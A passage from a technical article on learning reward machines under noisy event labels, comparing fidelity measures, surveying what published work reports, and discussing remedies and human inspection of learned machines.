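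Two machines are equivalent if they give the same outcome for every possible sequence of labels. Checking this means running both machines together from their initial states, following every label from every reachable pair of states, and looking for a pair in which only one machine accepts or only one rejects. A four-state machine and a ten-state one have at most 40 pairs of states, so with 256 labels the search follows at most 10,240 transitions. It also finds the shortest trace on which the machines disagree.

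Return under clean labels measures how well an agent performs with the learned machine when the detector is perfect. It removes the effect of acting on false reports, but it can't reveal a mistake in the machine that the policy never encounters.

The measures give different verdicts on the machines discussed above.

| Learned machine | Agreement on clean traces | Equivalent to the true machine? | Return under clean labels |
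|---|---|---|---|
| lacks the direct coffee-and-office edge | complete | no | full |
| lacks the spill rule | wrong on 4 of 1,500 dead-ends | no | lower if the agent takes the risky route |
| lacks the coffee step, on the map with the closed office | complete | no | full |
| ignores coffee fetched after B | wrong on the 100 deliveries that passed B | no | full if the agent avoids B |

All four machines fail strict equivalence, including the harmless first one. A more useful test adds the map to the search and follows only the labels that the agent's moves can produce. In OfficeWorld, the search covers at most 108 squares × 40 pairs × 4 moves, or 17,280 transitions. The first and third machines pass on their own maps, and the second and fourth fail. The third fails when the test is repeated on a map with an open office. The search can't list the states of a continuous environment such as WaterWorld,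 so the practical choice there is a large sample of clean traces.

Published results rarely include any of these measures.

| Work | What it reports | Does it measure fidelity? |
|---|---|---|
| both PROB-IRM papers | return with noisy labels | no |
| Dewidar and Umili | reward | no |
| Gaglione and colleagues | running time and formula size | no |
| Hyde and Santos | reward and number of machine states | partly |
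| Law and colleagues, graph test | accuracy on 1,000 new graphs | yes, agreement on clean examples |

The missing test would take a machine learned at a sensor confidence of 0.8 and run it with perfect labels. PROB-IRM's results at a confidence of 1.0 don't provide this test, because those agents also learned their machines from perfect labels.

### Remedies and their limits

A designer can give a few trusted traces infinite penalties and let the learner tolerate errors in the rest. If someone confirms that one spill was real, an infinite penalty on ⟨{coffee}, {D}⟩ makes the learner keep the spill rule, however many other dead-ends the agent records. The designer can also write a trusted trace by hand instead of taking it from an episode. For example, adding ⟨{office}⟩ as an incomplete trace restores the missing coffee step. But the designer has to know about a rule to write a trace for it,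 and must check the events in a trusted trace as well as its outcome.

Class weights protect rare outcomes, but not rare rules within a common outcome. They fail in the example because the four spills share a class with 1,496 other dead-ends. If spills were the only dead-ends, the four would share the whole penalty of 1,067, and ILASP would keep the rule. In the tea example, the weights also help keep the wrong reward in place.

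To address overgeneralisation, Parac and colleagues point to *Symbolic Task Inference in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2024). They say its method generates traces that the current machine accepts but the environment can't produce, and adds them to the learning task as negative examples. It repeats this until no such traces remain up to a chosen length. Parac and colleagues suggest a similar step for PROB-IRM but say that the right length depends on the task and is hard to choose. With eight events, occurring one at a time and never repeated immediately, the number of possible sequences grows from 392 at length three to 19,208 at length five.

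Noise would make this remedy harder to apply. A record of past traces may leave out some that are possible. If a CoffeeMail agent has never fetched the mail first, a learner that treats missing traces as impossible would rule out a correct solution. A false detection can cause the opposite error by adding an impossible trace to the record.

A person can look for missing rules by taking the traces that the machine fails to explain and grouping them by label sequence. A group that always has the same outcome, like the four spills, may indicate a missing rule, while a group that conflicts with many other traces of the same sequence is more likely to contain errors. A repeated detector mistake can also produce a consistent group, so the person has to check what happened in the episodes.

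The second is the machine. Reward machines for these tasks are small enough to read, and a person who knows the task would notice a missing coffee step or a strange condition about B, but someone who didn't know that coffee spills at D wouldn't notice an error in how the machine handles D. Reading the machine also can't reveal an error in what its propositions mean. "Coffee, then office" looks correct even if the detector also reports tea as coffee, so someone must check the detector's reports against the objects in front of it.
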